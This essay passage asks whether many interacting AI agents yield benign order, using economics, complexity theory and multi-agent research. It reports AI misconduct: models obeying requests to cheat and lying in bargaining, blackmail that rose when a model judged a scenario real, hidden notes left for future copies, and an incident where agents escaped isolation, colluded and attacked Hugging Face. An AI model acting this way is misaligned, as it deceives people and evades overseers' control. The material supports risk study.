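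AcaWiki's *Gifts and exchanges* explains that Arrow's 1972 essay was a critical review of a book by Richard Titmuss. Titmuss had argued that paying for blood discourages people from donating it. Arrow could not see why letting some people sell blood should make others less willing to give it.

A study of Israeli day-care centres suggested one possible reason. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted how often parents collected their children late from ten centres in Haifa. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels, about $2.70, for arriving more than ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks. The table gives average late arrivals per centre per week, calculated from the published data.

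| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that parents had thought of the teacher who waited as doing them a favour, which they ought not to abuse, but once there was a charge, they felt free to buy as much of her time as they liked. The other is that parents had feared the centre might do something drastic, such as expelling a child, and learned from the fine that the worst it would do was charge $2.70. Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell which was right. The second explanation does not involve morality, and it more easily explains why parents kept coming late after the fine ended, since they still knew that the centre was lenient.

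The result may also not generalize. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019) described a similar situation to people in an online survey. Fines reduced how often people expected to be late and did not change their moral view of lateness. Survey answers about an imaginary day-care centre are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents, but the original study covered only ten centres in one city. Gneezy and Rustichini also expected a large enough fine to reduce lateness. The safest conclusion is that a small charge can weaken an obligation that people had been keeping without knowing exactly what would happen if they broke it.

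### Cheating through a machine

Delegation can weaken restraint even when no price changes. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this. In the first, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point reported, so reporting only sixes raised their pay from 35 to 60 cents. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it.

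When people reported die rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. The share fell to about 75 per cent when they had to tell a program exactly what to report for each number, and to about 50 per cent when they chose example data to train it on. When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 per cent were honest. That last figure is low partly because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, but the main pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported rolls. People seem to find it easier to ask for a dishonest result if they don't have to spell out the lie.

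In a later experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. Requests to cheat were not significantly more common in the instructions for AI agents than in those for humans. Across the die-roll task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents obeyed about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat as much as possible, although they earned more by obeying. The language models obeyed about 60 per cent in the tax task and 95 per cent in the die-roll task.

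This difference could decide whether the flour market survives. Of the 390 people, 55 (14 per cent) said they told the machine to cheat fully. If human agents carried out 40 per cent of those requests, fewer than 6 per cent of all reports would be complete lies. If machines carried out 95 per cent, more than 13 per cent would be. The flour trade in the example collapses at about 9 per cent. The reports were about die rolls rather than flour, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that many employers' dishonest plans may fail because an employee refuses.

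Warning the models that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's usual response, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 still mostly obeyed requests to cheat. Adding a ban on misreporting die rolls to the end of the user's message worked best, though it is hard to write a ban for every kind of fraud. Newer models may refuse more often, but that would not make people choose them. In a further experiment, people who could see agents' records before choosing one preferred dishonest agents, so an honest model might lose customers.

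Delegation can improve people's behavior as well as worsen it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that groups facing a shared danger cooperated more when artificial agents acted for them. Perhaps it is easier to commit to a fair share in advance than to keep contributing while watching others hold back. In that game everyone lost if the group failed, whereas a false die report benefited the person who requested it.

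### Honest, or honest when watched?

Agents can mislead in more ways when bargaining than when reporting a die roll. In a 2025 study, Zhe Su and colleagues put language models in conversations where telling the truth conflicted with the models' goal, such as selling a product with a known flaw. Every model was truthful less than half the time, though some of the other answers were evasions rather than outright lies. Models also misled others in the vending simulation and in the contests for sales and votes.

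Agents can also be honest and still bargain without restraint. Hadfield and Koh point out that people gain an advantage by delegating to someone less eager to reach an agreement, and that an AI agent's eagerness is unusually easy to adjust. If the mill and the bakery each told its agent to refuse less than 6 of the available 10, they would never trade, although both would gain from an even split.

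Despite these results, training might eventually give agents steadier restraint than people have. Agents don't need money to live on, and they don't get tired or resentful. Developers can test them in thousands of tempting situations, which no employer can do with a job applicant. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, the models almost always reported honestly when someone asked them to.

An agent may have learned to behave well only when it seems to be in a test. In one of Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 to 0.4 per cent of test cases. The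 trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that recognising a test made it behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

People behave better under observation too, which is why Smith distinguished wanting praise from wanting to deserve it. But we understand other people's temptations fairly well, because we share them. Brunnermeier argues that people who can't interpret an AI agent's reasoning may also fail to detect that its aims differ from theirs. So good test results are a reason to trust an agent in situations that resemble the test, including most trade where someone will check the delivery. They are a weaker reason to trust it with a task that nobody will inspect.

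### Reputation without a lasting identity

An agent whose owner deletes it after a single order has no future orders to lose. In the flour example, it would gain 100 by cheating and lose nothing later. A system that linked each agent to its principal would put the principal's reputation at stake instead. The principal might also feel ashamed if the agent cheated, though less so if he had only set a dial to "maximize profit".

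Reputation could also attach to the underlying model. Suppose a thousand firms use the same model, and a single fraud by one of them costs the group a total of 1,000 in lost trust, shared equally. The firm that cheated gains 100 and loses 1, so it has little reason to protect the model's reputation. The developer has a much stronger reason, because it could lose customers among all thousand firms, provided victims can find out which model they dealt with.

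AI agents may make repeated contact rarer, even between businesses that last. If the bakery's agent spreads its monthly orders evenly among 20 equally good mills, each mill can expect one order every 20 months. If a mill cheated the bakery, the lost orders would then take 400 months, instead of 20, to cancel its gain. Shared records would restore the penalty. If the agents of 400 such bakeries all avoided a mill after it cheated one of them, the lost orders would cancel its gain in a month.

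Hadfield and Koh also describe a way for two programs to cooperate even if they will never meet again. Each reads the other's code and follows the rule "keep the bargain if your code is identical to mine, and otherwise cheat". Neither can gain by changing its rule, because the other would detect the change and cheat. This works in theory, but nobody can yet tell from a language model's billions of parameters whether it will keep a bargain, and each program would also need proof that the code it read is the code the other is running.

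Agents can preserve some of their history in notes. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude, expecting to lose its memory, tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Such notes could help an agent remember who had treated it fairly, but they could also help it continue an arrangement that its owner had tried to end.

Even accurate records leave out some of what Macaulay's buyers knew. A shared rating can show that a mill delivered late three times last winter. A buyer who had dealt with the miller for 20 years might also know whether to believe him when he blamed a flood for the delays.

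## Do local failures stay local?

When a flood closes one mill, its customers buy flour from another, and most of the town never hears about it. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. In such a system, a failure does most of its damage nearby and reaches distant parts late and weakened.

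Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at widely different temperatures, those within each room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, but the rooms may still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature. The thick walls only delay the heat, but if a heater jams in one room, they give someone days rather than hours to switch it off before the whole building is too hot.

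Simon thought economies mostly had this structure, because the price of a good depends mainly on the prices of a few others. He noted that consumers are an exception, because they buy from nearly every industry and a change in their spending affects most of the economy directly. A popular AI model could become another exception if firms in every industry used it.

### Two watchmakers

Simon also told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts and often have to stop to answer the phone. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable blocks of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger block, and joins ten larger blocks into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the block he is working on.

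Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. The probability that Tempus adds 1,000 parts without one is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten pieces each, and he finishes about 90 per cent of them at the first attempt. On average, completing n pieces in a row takes

(0.99^−n − 1) / 0.01

steps, counting the ones that interruptions waste. This comes to about 2.3 million steps for Tempus. For Hora it is 10.6 steps per assembly, or about 1,170 for the whole watch, so he works about 2,000 times as fast. Simon's own rough estimate was 4,000. It is higher because he compared only the work that each man loses in an interruption, although Hora completes most of his assemblies without one.

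The phone rings equally often for both men, but each call can destroy less of Hora's work because he builds in blocks. The blocks protect him only against interruptions, though. If he puts a faulty part in a block, the block still holds together, and the fault ends up in the watch.

### Failures that are hard to understand and hard to stop

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are almost inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways the operators don't expect or can't see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled, but its engineers understand fairly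 well how it can fail.

A nuclear power station has both properties. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while a control-panel light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Perrow doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, because each one adds complexity. He also thought that complexity and tight coupling required opposite kinds of management. People facing a complex failure need freedom to investigate and improvise, but a tightly coupled system requires everyone to follow a prepared plan at once. Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have both properties and still have very few serious accidents. Perrow also classified industries by judgment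 instead of measuring them, so his theory is more useful as a warning than as a forecast. An agent ecosystem would probably be both complex and tightly coupled, since agents act quickly and people often can't tell why an agent did something.

### How many links can a system bear?

In 1972 the ecologist Robert May calculated when connections alone make a system unstable. He imagined S species that would each return to normal after a small disturbance if left alone, and then linked them at random. C is the share of possible links that exist, and σ is the typical strength of a link compared with a species' own tendency to recover. Allesina Lab, a research group in theoretical ecology, gives his result in this form: the system is almost surely stable if

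σ√(SC) < 1

and almost surely unstable if the left side is greater than 1.

With 100 members each linked to a tenth of the others, √(SC) is √10, or about 3.16, so the system is stable up to an interaction strength of about 0.32. With 1,000 members linked at the same rate, the limit falls to 0.1. But if each of the 1,000 members had only about ten links, the limit would stay at about 0.32. In this model, an ecosystem of agents could therefore grow without becoming less stable, as long as each agent dealt with no more partners than before.

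May also gave an example that supports Simon's view of separate groups. Twelve species with random links had almost no chance of being stable, but the chance rose to 35 per cent when he arranged the same number of links within three separate groups of four. Since the whole system is stable only when all three groups are, each group must be stable about 70 per cent of the time. So at least one group would be stable in about 97 per cent of cases, and an unstable group could not disturb it.

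Ecologists have argued about May's result ever since, because real ecosystems contain many species with many links. One answer is that links in nature are not random. According to *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, links between predators and prey make a system more stable, while competition and mutual benefit make it less so. When rabbits multiply, foxes have more to eat and their numbers grow, which brings the number of rabbits back down. Two ecosystems with the same number of links could therefore behave very differently. Agents that buy because others are buying push a rising price higher. An agent that checks another's work, or sells when others have pushed a price too high, may instead keep a mistake or a price rise from growing.

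### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

May's condition applies only to small disturbances. In 2015 Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi studied both small and large ones in a model of banks that lend to one another.

A simplified example shows their main result. Ten banks can each lose 10 before they fail, and a failed bank passes the rest of its loss to the banks it owes. In one network, each bank owes equal amounts to all the others. In a second network, the banks are paired, and each deals only with its partner. The banks' debts are large enough to transmit the losses below.

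| Loss at one bank | Failures if all ten are linked | Failures if linked in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1 | 2 |
| 145 | 10 | 2 |

If a bank in the fully linked network loses 55, it absorbs 10 and the other nine lose 5 each, so they survive. If it loses 145, the others lose 15 each and they all fail. The other nine fail when the loss exceeds 100, the total the ten banks can absorb. In the paired network, the bank's partner fails in both cases, and people outside the network bear what the two banks can't absorb.

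Links between banks can therefore help or harm. Small losses are more common than large ones, so the fully linked network may look safer for many years before it collapses.

Dividing a financial loss among nine banks makes it smaller for each, but when an agent sends a false message to nine others, each gets the whole message. Extra links between agents can help if the recipients compare what they know and reject the message. Otherwise, they only spread the mistake. So firms may be wise to share financial losses widely, through insurance for example, while strictly limiting what a message from outside can make their agents do.

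### What connects AI agents

Agents with different principals can affect one another through the services they share. Many depend on the same few AI models, which depend on the same few cloud companies. On 20 October 2025, a software fault in Amazon's cloud business disrupted banks, games and messaging apps in several countries, though many of these firms had nothing in common except their supplier.

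Common protocols and tools also connect agents. If agents from a thousand firms use the same currency converter, a fault in it can give them all wrong prices. Before common standards, each firm would have had to build its own connection to the converter, and many wouldn't have bothered.

Agents also act on one another's messages. A false claim spreads among them much as a disease does, growing if each agent that accepts it passes it on to more than one other on average. In a channel with ten readers, this happens if each reader has more than a 10 per cent chance of accepting the claim. Wang and Saxena calculate from published tests that one compromised agent could start an outbreak in such a channel, even if the readers used the leading model that best resisted hidden instructions.

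Agents that never communicate can still affect one another through prices, as traders did in the 2010 flash crash before trading paused. Cutting the links between agents would not prevent every joint failure, because agents built on the same model can make the same mistake without any contact.

Human delay and incompatible systems used to block some of these routes by accident. If a mill's order form doesn't work with a bakery's accounts, the bakery's manager has to retype the figures, and she may notice that the form says 1,000 sacks instead of 100. An AI agent can read either format, so the bakery will probably let it do the job and may not realise that this also removes a check.

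Suppose a mistake has to pass through five firms, and a person at each has a 30 per cent chance of catching it. It gets through all five 17 per cent of the time. If agents replace the people and each has only a 5 per cent chance of catching it, that rises to 77 per cent. But automation is dangerous here only if nothing replaces the human check. A careful agent might catch more errors than a bored clerk, and people also make mistakes of their own when they retype figures.

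### How far errors spread in tests

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular systems for organising teams of agents. They gave the first agent in each team a plausible but false, outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six systems, every agent ended up relying on it, including, in some teams, an agent whose job was to review the others' work.

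How far the false statement spread depended on where it started. In two systems where a supervisor directed several workers, it reached every agent when it started with the supervisor. When it started with a worker, it reached only 10 per cent of agents in one system and 16 per cent in the other.

Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for early growth. For a group of n agents that all read one another's messages, it is

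β(n − 1) > δ

where β is the chance that an agent adopts the statement from one colleague in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. In teams organised this way, they estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, so the statement would spread even in a group of two. But they had put it in the first agent's basic instructions, which models learn to follow. An ordinary mistake in a message might spread less.

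Intervening at step 2 left one round of work that relied on the error, and waiting until step 6 left nearly four. The researchers conclude that errors become harder to reverse as a project goes on. This is plausible, but the number of affected rounds would grow with the delay even if late corrections were just as easy as early ones.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, found that a factual error did much less damage when it was given to one agent than when it was in the shared task. They tested three Qwen models in six kinds of team, on questions that required facts from several documents. An error given to one agent reduced the teams' average accuracy by only about 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared task received the same error. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but its teams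 still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared task.

Xie and colleagues counted agents that relied on a false statement, while Yu and colleagues counted correct final answers. But the difference in their results probably also reflects what the other agents could see. When Yu and colleagues misled one agent, others that read the task still had the correct version. This suggests that a local error is more likely to stay local if agents can check the original evidence as well as one another's summaries.

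Yu and colleagues also tested a method for finding a faulty agent. It accounts for errors that an agent receives from others, and it identified a disabled agent 77 per cent of the time. A simpler method that used only changes in each agent's own behaviour did so 43 per cent of the time. In a further test, disabling some agents' functions cut accuracy from 32 to 17 per cent, and repairing at most one agent, chosen by the method, raised it to 31 per cent. The method requires someone to observe what passes between the agents. A company can do this for its own team, but probably nobody could in a market of agents with different principals.

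Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently, but only 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. The independent agents didn't talk to one another, so the 17.2-fold figure can't measure how errors spread between them. It also comes from records of the agents' work, not from the share of wrong answers. The comparison does suggest that a coordinator can catch mistakes before they affect the result. But relying on a coordinator is risky because its own mistakes can reach every agent, as the supervisors in Xie and colleagues' tests show.

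### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known failure to keep agents separate began in a test. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, meant to work in isolation, to measure how well they could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

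No one had told the agents in the Hugging Face incident to mount an attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found others with the same problem. They divided the work and left notes, so one agent could continue where another had stopped. The notes preserved the group's progress when an individual agent's run ended, as Hora's stable blocks preserved his when he was interrupted.

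Some agents refused to take part, and a few described the attack as unethical. Another recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent, which had no authority to give permission, told it to.

OpenAI had put the agents in separate environments, but one shared service connected them. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which erased an earlier message board, but by 8 July the agents had made another. An internal team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover the agents' attack on Hugging Face came only on 19 July. OpenAI believes, in hindsight, that its present monitoring would have warned staff more than a day before the agents broke in.

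OpenAI's staff should now pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the average rate in METR's data, the agents would have exchanged nearly 300 messages and files in that time. Other companies may be less prepared. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72 per cent of American banks had no way to shut down a faulty AI model or no procedure for reporting its failures.

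A single test can't show how often agents would do this in ordinary use. These agents belonged to one company, worked on similar tasks and had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. The main agent was an unusually persistent research model. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems. Agents working for competing firms might also have less reason to help one another. METR's account is also limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

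Still, the incident is strong evidence against testing agents only one at a time. An agent alone with an impossible task could not have joined a group, followed another agent's orders or continued another agent's work, so testing it would have missed much of what made these agents dangerous.

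## Should many interacting AI systems be expected to produce benign order?

How much the Hugging Face incident should change someone's mind depends on their prior, the probability they gave to benign order before considering that case. Suppose such an incident is three times as likely if agent ecosystems generally turn out harmful as it is if they turn out benign. Someone who had given benign order a 90 per cent chance should now give it 75 per cent, and someone who had given it 50 per cent should now give it 25. Nobody has yet watched a large agent ecosystem for years, so the prior still matters a great deal.

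### Could the law protect people from capable machines?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, gave an early argument for optimism in 2009. In *Prefer Law to Values* he asks readers to imagine having to retire in another country. They would look for low prices, people they like and safety from robbery, and would hardly care how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. Hanson thinks people should choose future machines in the same way. While machines are roughly as capable as people, people should want productive partners who obey the law. Once machines are far more capable, people will have little to sell but could live comfortably on their property, as long as the machines respect it. He expects the machines to respect it if they rely on the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

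Hanson saw that newcomers with votes might overturn the law. His commenters feared something worse, that the machines would agree to exterminate people. He replied the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, that everyone else could already combine to rob people over 100 years old, but don't. Organising the robbery would be expensive, and each robber would worry that his own group might be next. The victims also have friends and trading partners, so they would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest other victims.

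The fear of being robbed next can strongly deter robbery. If a group owns 2 per cent of all wealth and everyone else robs it, the robbers become only about 2 per cent richer. Let s be the victims' share of wealth and p the chance that a robber later loses everything because the robbery set a precedent. On average, the robber's wealth is multiplied by (1 − p)/(1 − s), so he gains only if p is smaller than s. By this calculation, people are safest when they own little. If they still owned half of all wealth when machines became strong enough to take it, robbery would be profitable on average at any risk below 50 per cent. Hanson's argument is therefore weakest during the transition, when people would still own most wealth.

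Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, examines his reasoning in *Might Law Save Us from Uncaring AI*. She agrees that fear of punishment and of being next would restrain machines as well as people, but points out that compassion also stops people from robbing the old, and machines might not have it. She adds that a robbery sets less of a precedent if an obvious line separates the victims from everyone else. Machines that robbed all humans could treat humans as a special case, which would make p close to zero. Grace recommends a mix of many kinds of machines and human-machine combinations, all under the same law, so that no such line exists.

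Plotting may also be easier for machines. If 700 independent agents each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a plot, the chance that they would all keep quiet would be less than 0.1 per cent. If they were copies that always decided alike, the chance would be 99 per cent. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, although others refused. That attack was on an outsider, so it doesn't show that agents would abandon a law that protected them. Hanson gives good reasons why a law might last once many different powerful agents depend on it, but he says less about how they would come to depend on it.

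### Bargaining over everything

Seb Krier makes a more recent case for decentralised order in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from Coase's point that a polluter and his neighbours could settle their dispute privately if bargaining cost nothing.

For example, a delivery company could save $3 by sending a truck down a quiet street where 20 households would each accept 10 cents to put up with the fumes. Everyone gains if the company pays the $2 and uses the street. But if negotiating with each household costs 20 cents, or $4 in all, the deal isn't worth making. Krier expects personal agents to make such deals in a split second. He also expects the agents of 10,000 residents to form a coalition almost instantly if a factory wants to increase its emissions.

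These deals depend on the residents having a right to clean air and on someone enforcing the payment. Krier suggests automatic escrow and reputation systems for enforcement. He also acknowledges Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. Much easier negotiation would not make such a promise more believable, whether it came from a government or a powerful AI system.

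It also wouldn't make people honest about what they want. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and it is uncertain whether a trade is worthwhile, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Each side gains by bluffing, so some worthwhile trades fail. Krier proposes pooling homeowners' minimum prices into one offer to a developer and taxing owners on the values they claim. This might reduce bluffing, but somebody would have to set and collect the tax.

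A reader commenting on the essay on the Cosmos Institute's website objects that rich people would have better agents and could use them to cheat the payment system. Cosmos Institute's *The Division of Judgment* adds that agents able to strike bargains for people could also organise their lives from above. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a small experiment, now under way, in which agents propose dinners and negotiate community decisions for people at an event. The results may have little bearing on factories, because people at a dinner have few reasons to bluff.

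### When competition leaves no room for people

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered multipolar outcomes, in which many powerful AI systems are under different control and none is dominant. He pointed out that owners can copy a digital worker in minutes and will keep doing so until another copy earns no more than it costs to run. If running one costs $1 an hour, a person who needs $10 an hour to live cannot compete for the same work. Bostrom compared people to US horses, whose number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s.

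Unlike horses, people own capital, and Bostrom accepted that they might live very well on it if their property stayed secure. This is close to Hanson's picture of retirement. But Bostrom also worried about the machines themselves, because competition would favour minds that work cheaply, whether or not their lives are worth living. In the extreme case, a hugely productive economy might contain no conscious beings to enjoy it. He also doubted that a multipolar world would stay multipolar, since one system or alliance might later take control. He did not estimate how likely these scenarios are.

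In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a slower failure in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt management software, and the most automated ones win business because they act faster. These companies come to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction and machinery, until as a group they need nothing from anyone else. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

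Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that would continue even if different agents carried out its parts. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that market structure accounts for such a failure better than particular firms' choices do. If one company slowed down, another would take its customers.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, asked why a company whose AI systems really served its shareholders would let them suffocate, when it could automate and grow as fast as its rivals and spend the proceeds on whatever its owners wanted. Critch answered that supervision is a competitive disadvantage. Weekly meetings between the board and its automated chief executive slow the company down, so the board tells the system to stop consulting it. Every board would prefer that all the companies slowed down, but the boards fail to agree.

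Much therefore depends on how much supervision slows growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the unsupervised one grows 10 per cent a month. If the supervised one grows 9 per cent a month, it will have 37 per cent of their combined business after five years, but only 6 per cent if it grows 5 per cent a month. Critch and Christiano agreed that looking after people would be a small burden in the long run, but Critch thought that ignoring them might give a decisive advantage early on.

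Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That calculation is right for a series of decisions in which any mistake is fatal. It is too pessimistic where people can find and correct mistakes, as they usually can with a bad purchase. The last part of Critch's story also requires governments to spend years failing to stop companies from consuming the oxygen. His account of why boards give up supervision is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on that ending.

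### Rules for a market of agents

Other researchers think the outcome depends on how people design the market. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether people planned them and by their permeability, meaning how easily events inside them affect the human economy. The unplanned economy they expect would be highly permeable, so a crash among agents could quickly spread to the human economy. No single company can prevent this, because permeability results from many separate decisions about what agents may do.

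One proposal is to give every user's agent the same budget of a special currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The aim is that no user would rather have what another user's agent obtained. Equal budgets remove one advantage of wealth, but a better agent might still get more from the same budget.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence might first appear in a network of agents rather than in one model. For example, one agent could find company filings, another could extract the figures and a third could analyse them, so the group could do work that no member could do alone. If enough skills were combined this way, the network might be able to do nearly everything a person can, even though no developer had built or tested it as a whole. Krier is also an author of this paper, but its proposals need much more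 central control than those in his essay. The table lists some of the paper's proposals.

| Proposed rule | How it would work | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Insulation | Checkpoints control what enters and leaves the agents' market | Agents are useful only if they can affect the world outside |
| Charges for side effects | An agent pays more to add redundant data to a shared database | Someone has to measure the harm |
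| Deposits | An agent loses a bond if an AI overseer finds it malicious or negligent | Other agents may manipulate the overseer |
| Registered roles | An agent registered as a data analyst can use only the tools for that job | Agents with different roles can combine their permissions |
| Secret alarm levels | Agents cannot keep their activity just below a known limit | Honest users may not know why the market stopped their agents |
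| Limits on power | Overseers inspect groups that collect too much computing power | It may be unclear which agents belong to a group |

Safe agents may also lose business to careless ones, which can be cheaper and faster because safety checks take time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, but this requires customers to be able to tell safe agents from careless ones.

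Most of the rules in the table belong to the first of four layers of defence, the design of the market. The second is safety standards for each agent. The third is monitoring, which includes the secret alarm levels, and the fourth is outside regulation, which includes the limits on power. If each layer independently missed 10 per cent of dangerous events, all four would miss one in 10,000. But if there were also a 2 per cent chance of a weakness that defeats every layer, such as a trick that fools the one model they all use, the failure rate would be about 2 per cent, or 200 times as high. Tomašev and colleagues say that the layers' failures must be largely uncorrelated, so an operator should not run the agents, the overseers and the judges on copies of the same model.

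They also warn that whoever captured the central controls could switch them off or use them as a weapon. Insulation conflicts with what Hanson and Grace recommend, because a separate market with its own currency, taxes and rules for agents draws the line between machines and people that Grace wanted to avoid. For today's agents, which own nothing, preventing a crash from spreading seems more important than avoiding that line. That might change if machines had property and interests of their own to defend.

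### Which cases should count?

A prior based on markets that work today can overstate how often decentralised order is benign, because those markets are the ones that lasted. Suppose 100 orders begin without a designer and 40 are benign. If 90 per cent of the benign orders and 20 per cent of the harmful ones survive, 36 benign and 12 harmful orders remain. An observer who saw only the survivors would put the benign share at 75 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

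A fairer sample would include failures such as the American bank panics of the early 1930s. More than 9,000 banks failed in four years, although depositors had secure property and valid contracts. The banks lacked loose coupling, because trouble at one gave people a reason to withdraw from others. Federal deposit insurance began in 1934, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Insurance was only part of the reason, because the government had already closed many weak banks and put capital into others.

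Cod fishing off Newfoundland failed for two reasons in turn. Until 1977, fleets from many countries could fish most of the area, so a captain who left fish in the sea was mostly leaving them for his rivals. Canada then took control of the waters out to 200 miles and limited the catch. But its scientists overestimated how many fish were left, so the limits were too high, and in 1992 the government had to close the fishery. Settling who owned the fish did not stop overfishing, because the information needed to correct it was wrong.

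The Atlantic slave trade is a harder case for the view that working markets are benign. Traders had secure property, enforceable contracts, insurance, competition and networks of trust. The trade lasted about 350 years and carried more than 12 million Africans, so it also passes the test of survival. But the people it sold had no property in their own persons and no freedom to leave. The law protected the traders from one another and treated their victims as goods. Hanson's proposal therefore requires that people keep full legal standing, since a law that kept the peace among machines could still fail to protect humans.

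Benign order looks even rarer if the sample also includes ecosystems, where animals can take what they need by force, as Miller and Drexler noted. There is no neutral way to decide how many ecosystems to count for each stock exchange, so a single success rate would depend mostly on the choice of cases. It is more useful to compare cases by the conditions they met.

Even that comparison has limits. Gurney and Morstatter point out that the human record contains many institutions but only one kind of participant. Humans can't copy their skills exactly or exist for a single task. This is a reason to be less confident in any expectation drawn from history, whether hopeful or gloomy.

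### Do all the conditions have to hold?

The chance of benign order also depends on how the conditions combine. Seven of these conditions are secure property, enforcement, exit, informative prices, varied judgment, trust and slow change. If benign order needs all seven, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding in some agent ecosystem, the chance of benign order is 0.8^7, or about 21 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is illustrative and doesn't come from any measurement.

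Some conditions can partly replace others. Macaulay's businessmen relied on trust where enforcement was too expensive, and strangers can trade without trust if a court will enforce payment. Varied judgment and slow change may be another pair. If people judge differently, fewer make the same mistake at once, and if change is slow, they have time to correct a mistake they share. If meeting either condition in a pair is enough, each pair has a 96 per cent chance of being satisfied, and the chance of benign order rises to 0.96² × 0.8³, or about 47 per cent.

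A substitute is useless if it fails at the same time as what it replaces. An agent that its owner can delete and replace is hard to sue and has no reputation to protect, so both trust and enforcement fail. One update to a widely used model can change thousands of agents at once and make them alike. If both members of each pair always failed together, the chance would fall back to 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent.

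The whole list of conditions may also not be independent. If each condition still has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all seven hold could be as high as 80 per cent, if they always fail together, or as low as zero, if at least one is always missing. By the theory of the second best, supplying a missing condition can even make things worse while others are absent. So 21 per cent is a poor forecast. But the calculation shows that someone can be fairly optimistic about every condition and still be pessimistic about the whole. It also shows that a lasting identity for agents would be especially valuable, because two conditions depend on it.

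### Different answers for different markets

If "benign" requires Pareto efficiency, we should expect almost every agent ecosystem to fail that standard, as almost every human market does. Under the other two standards, the answer depends on the setting. The table gives a rough judgment for agents like today's.

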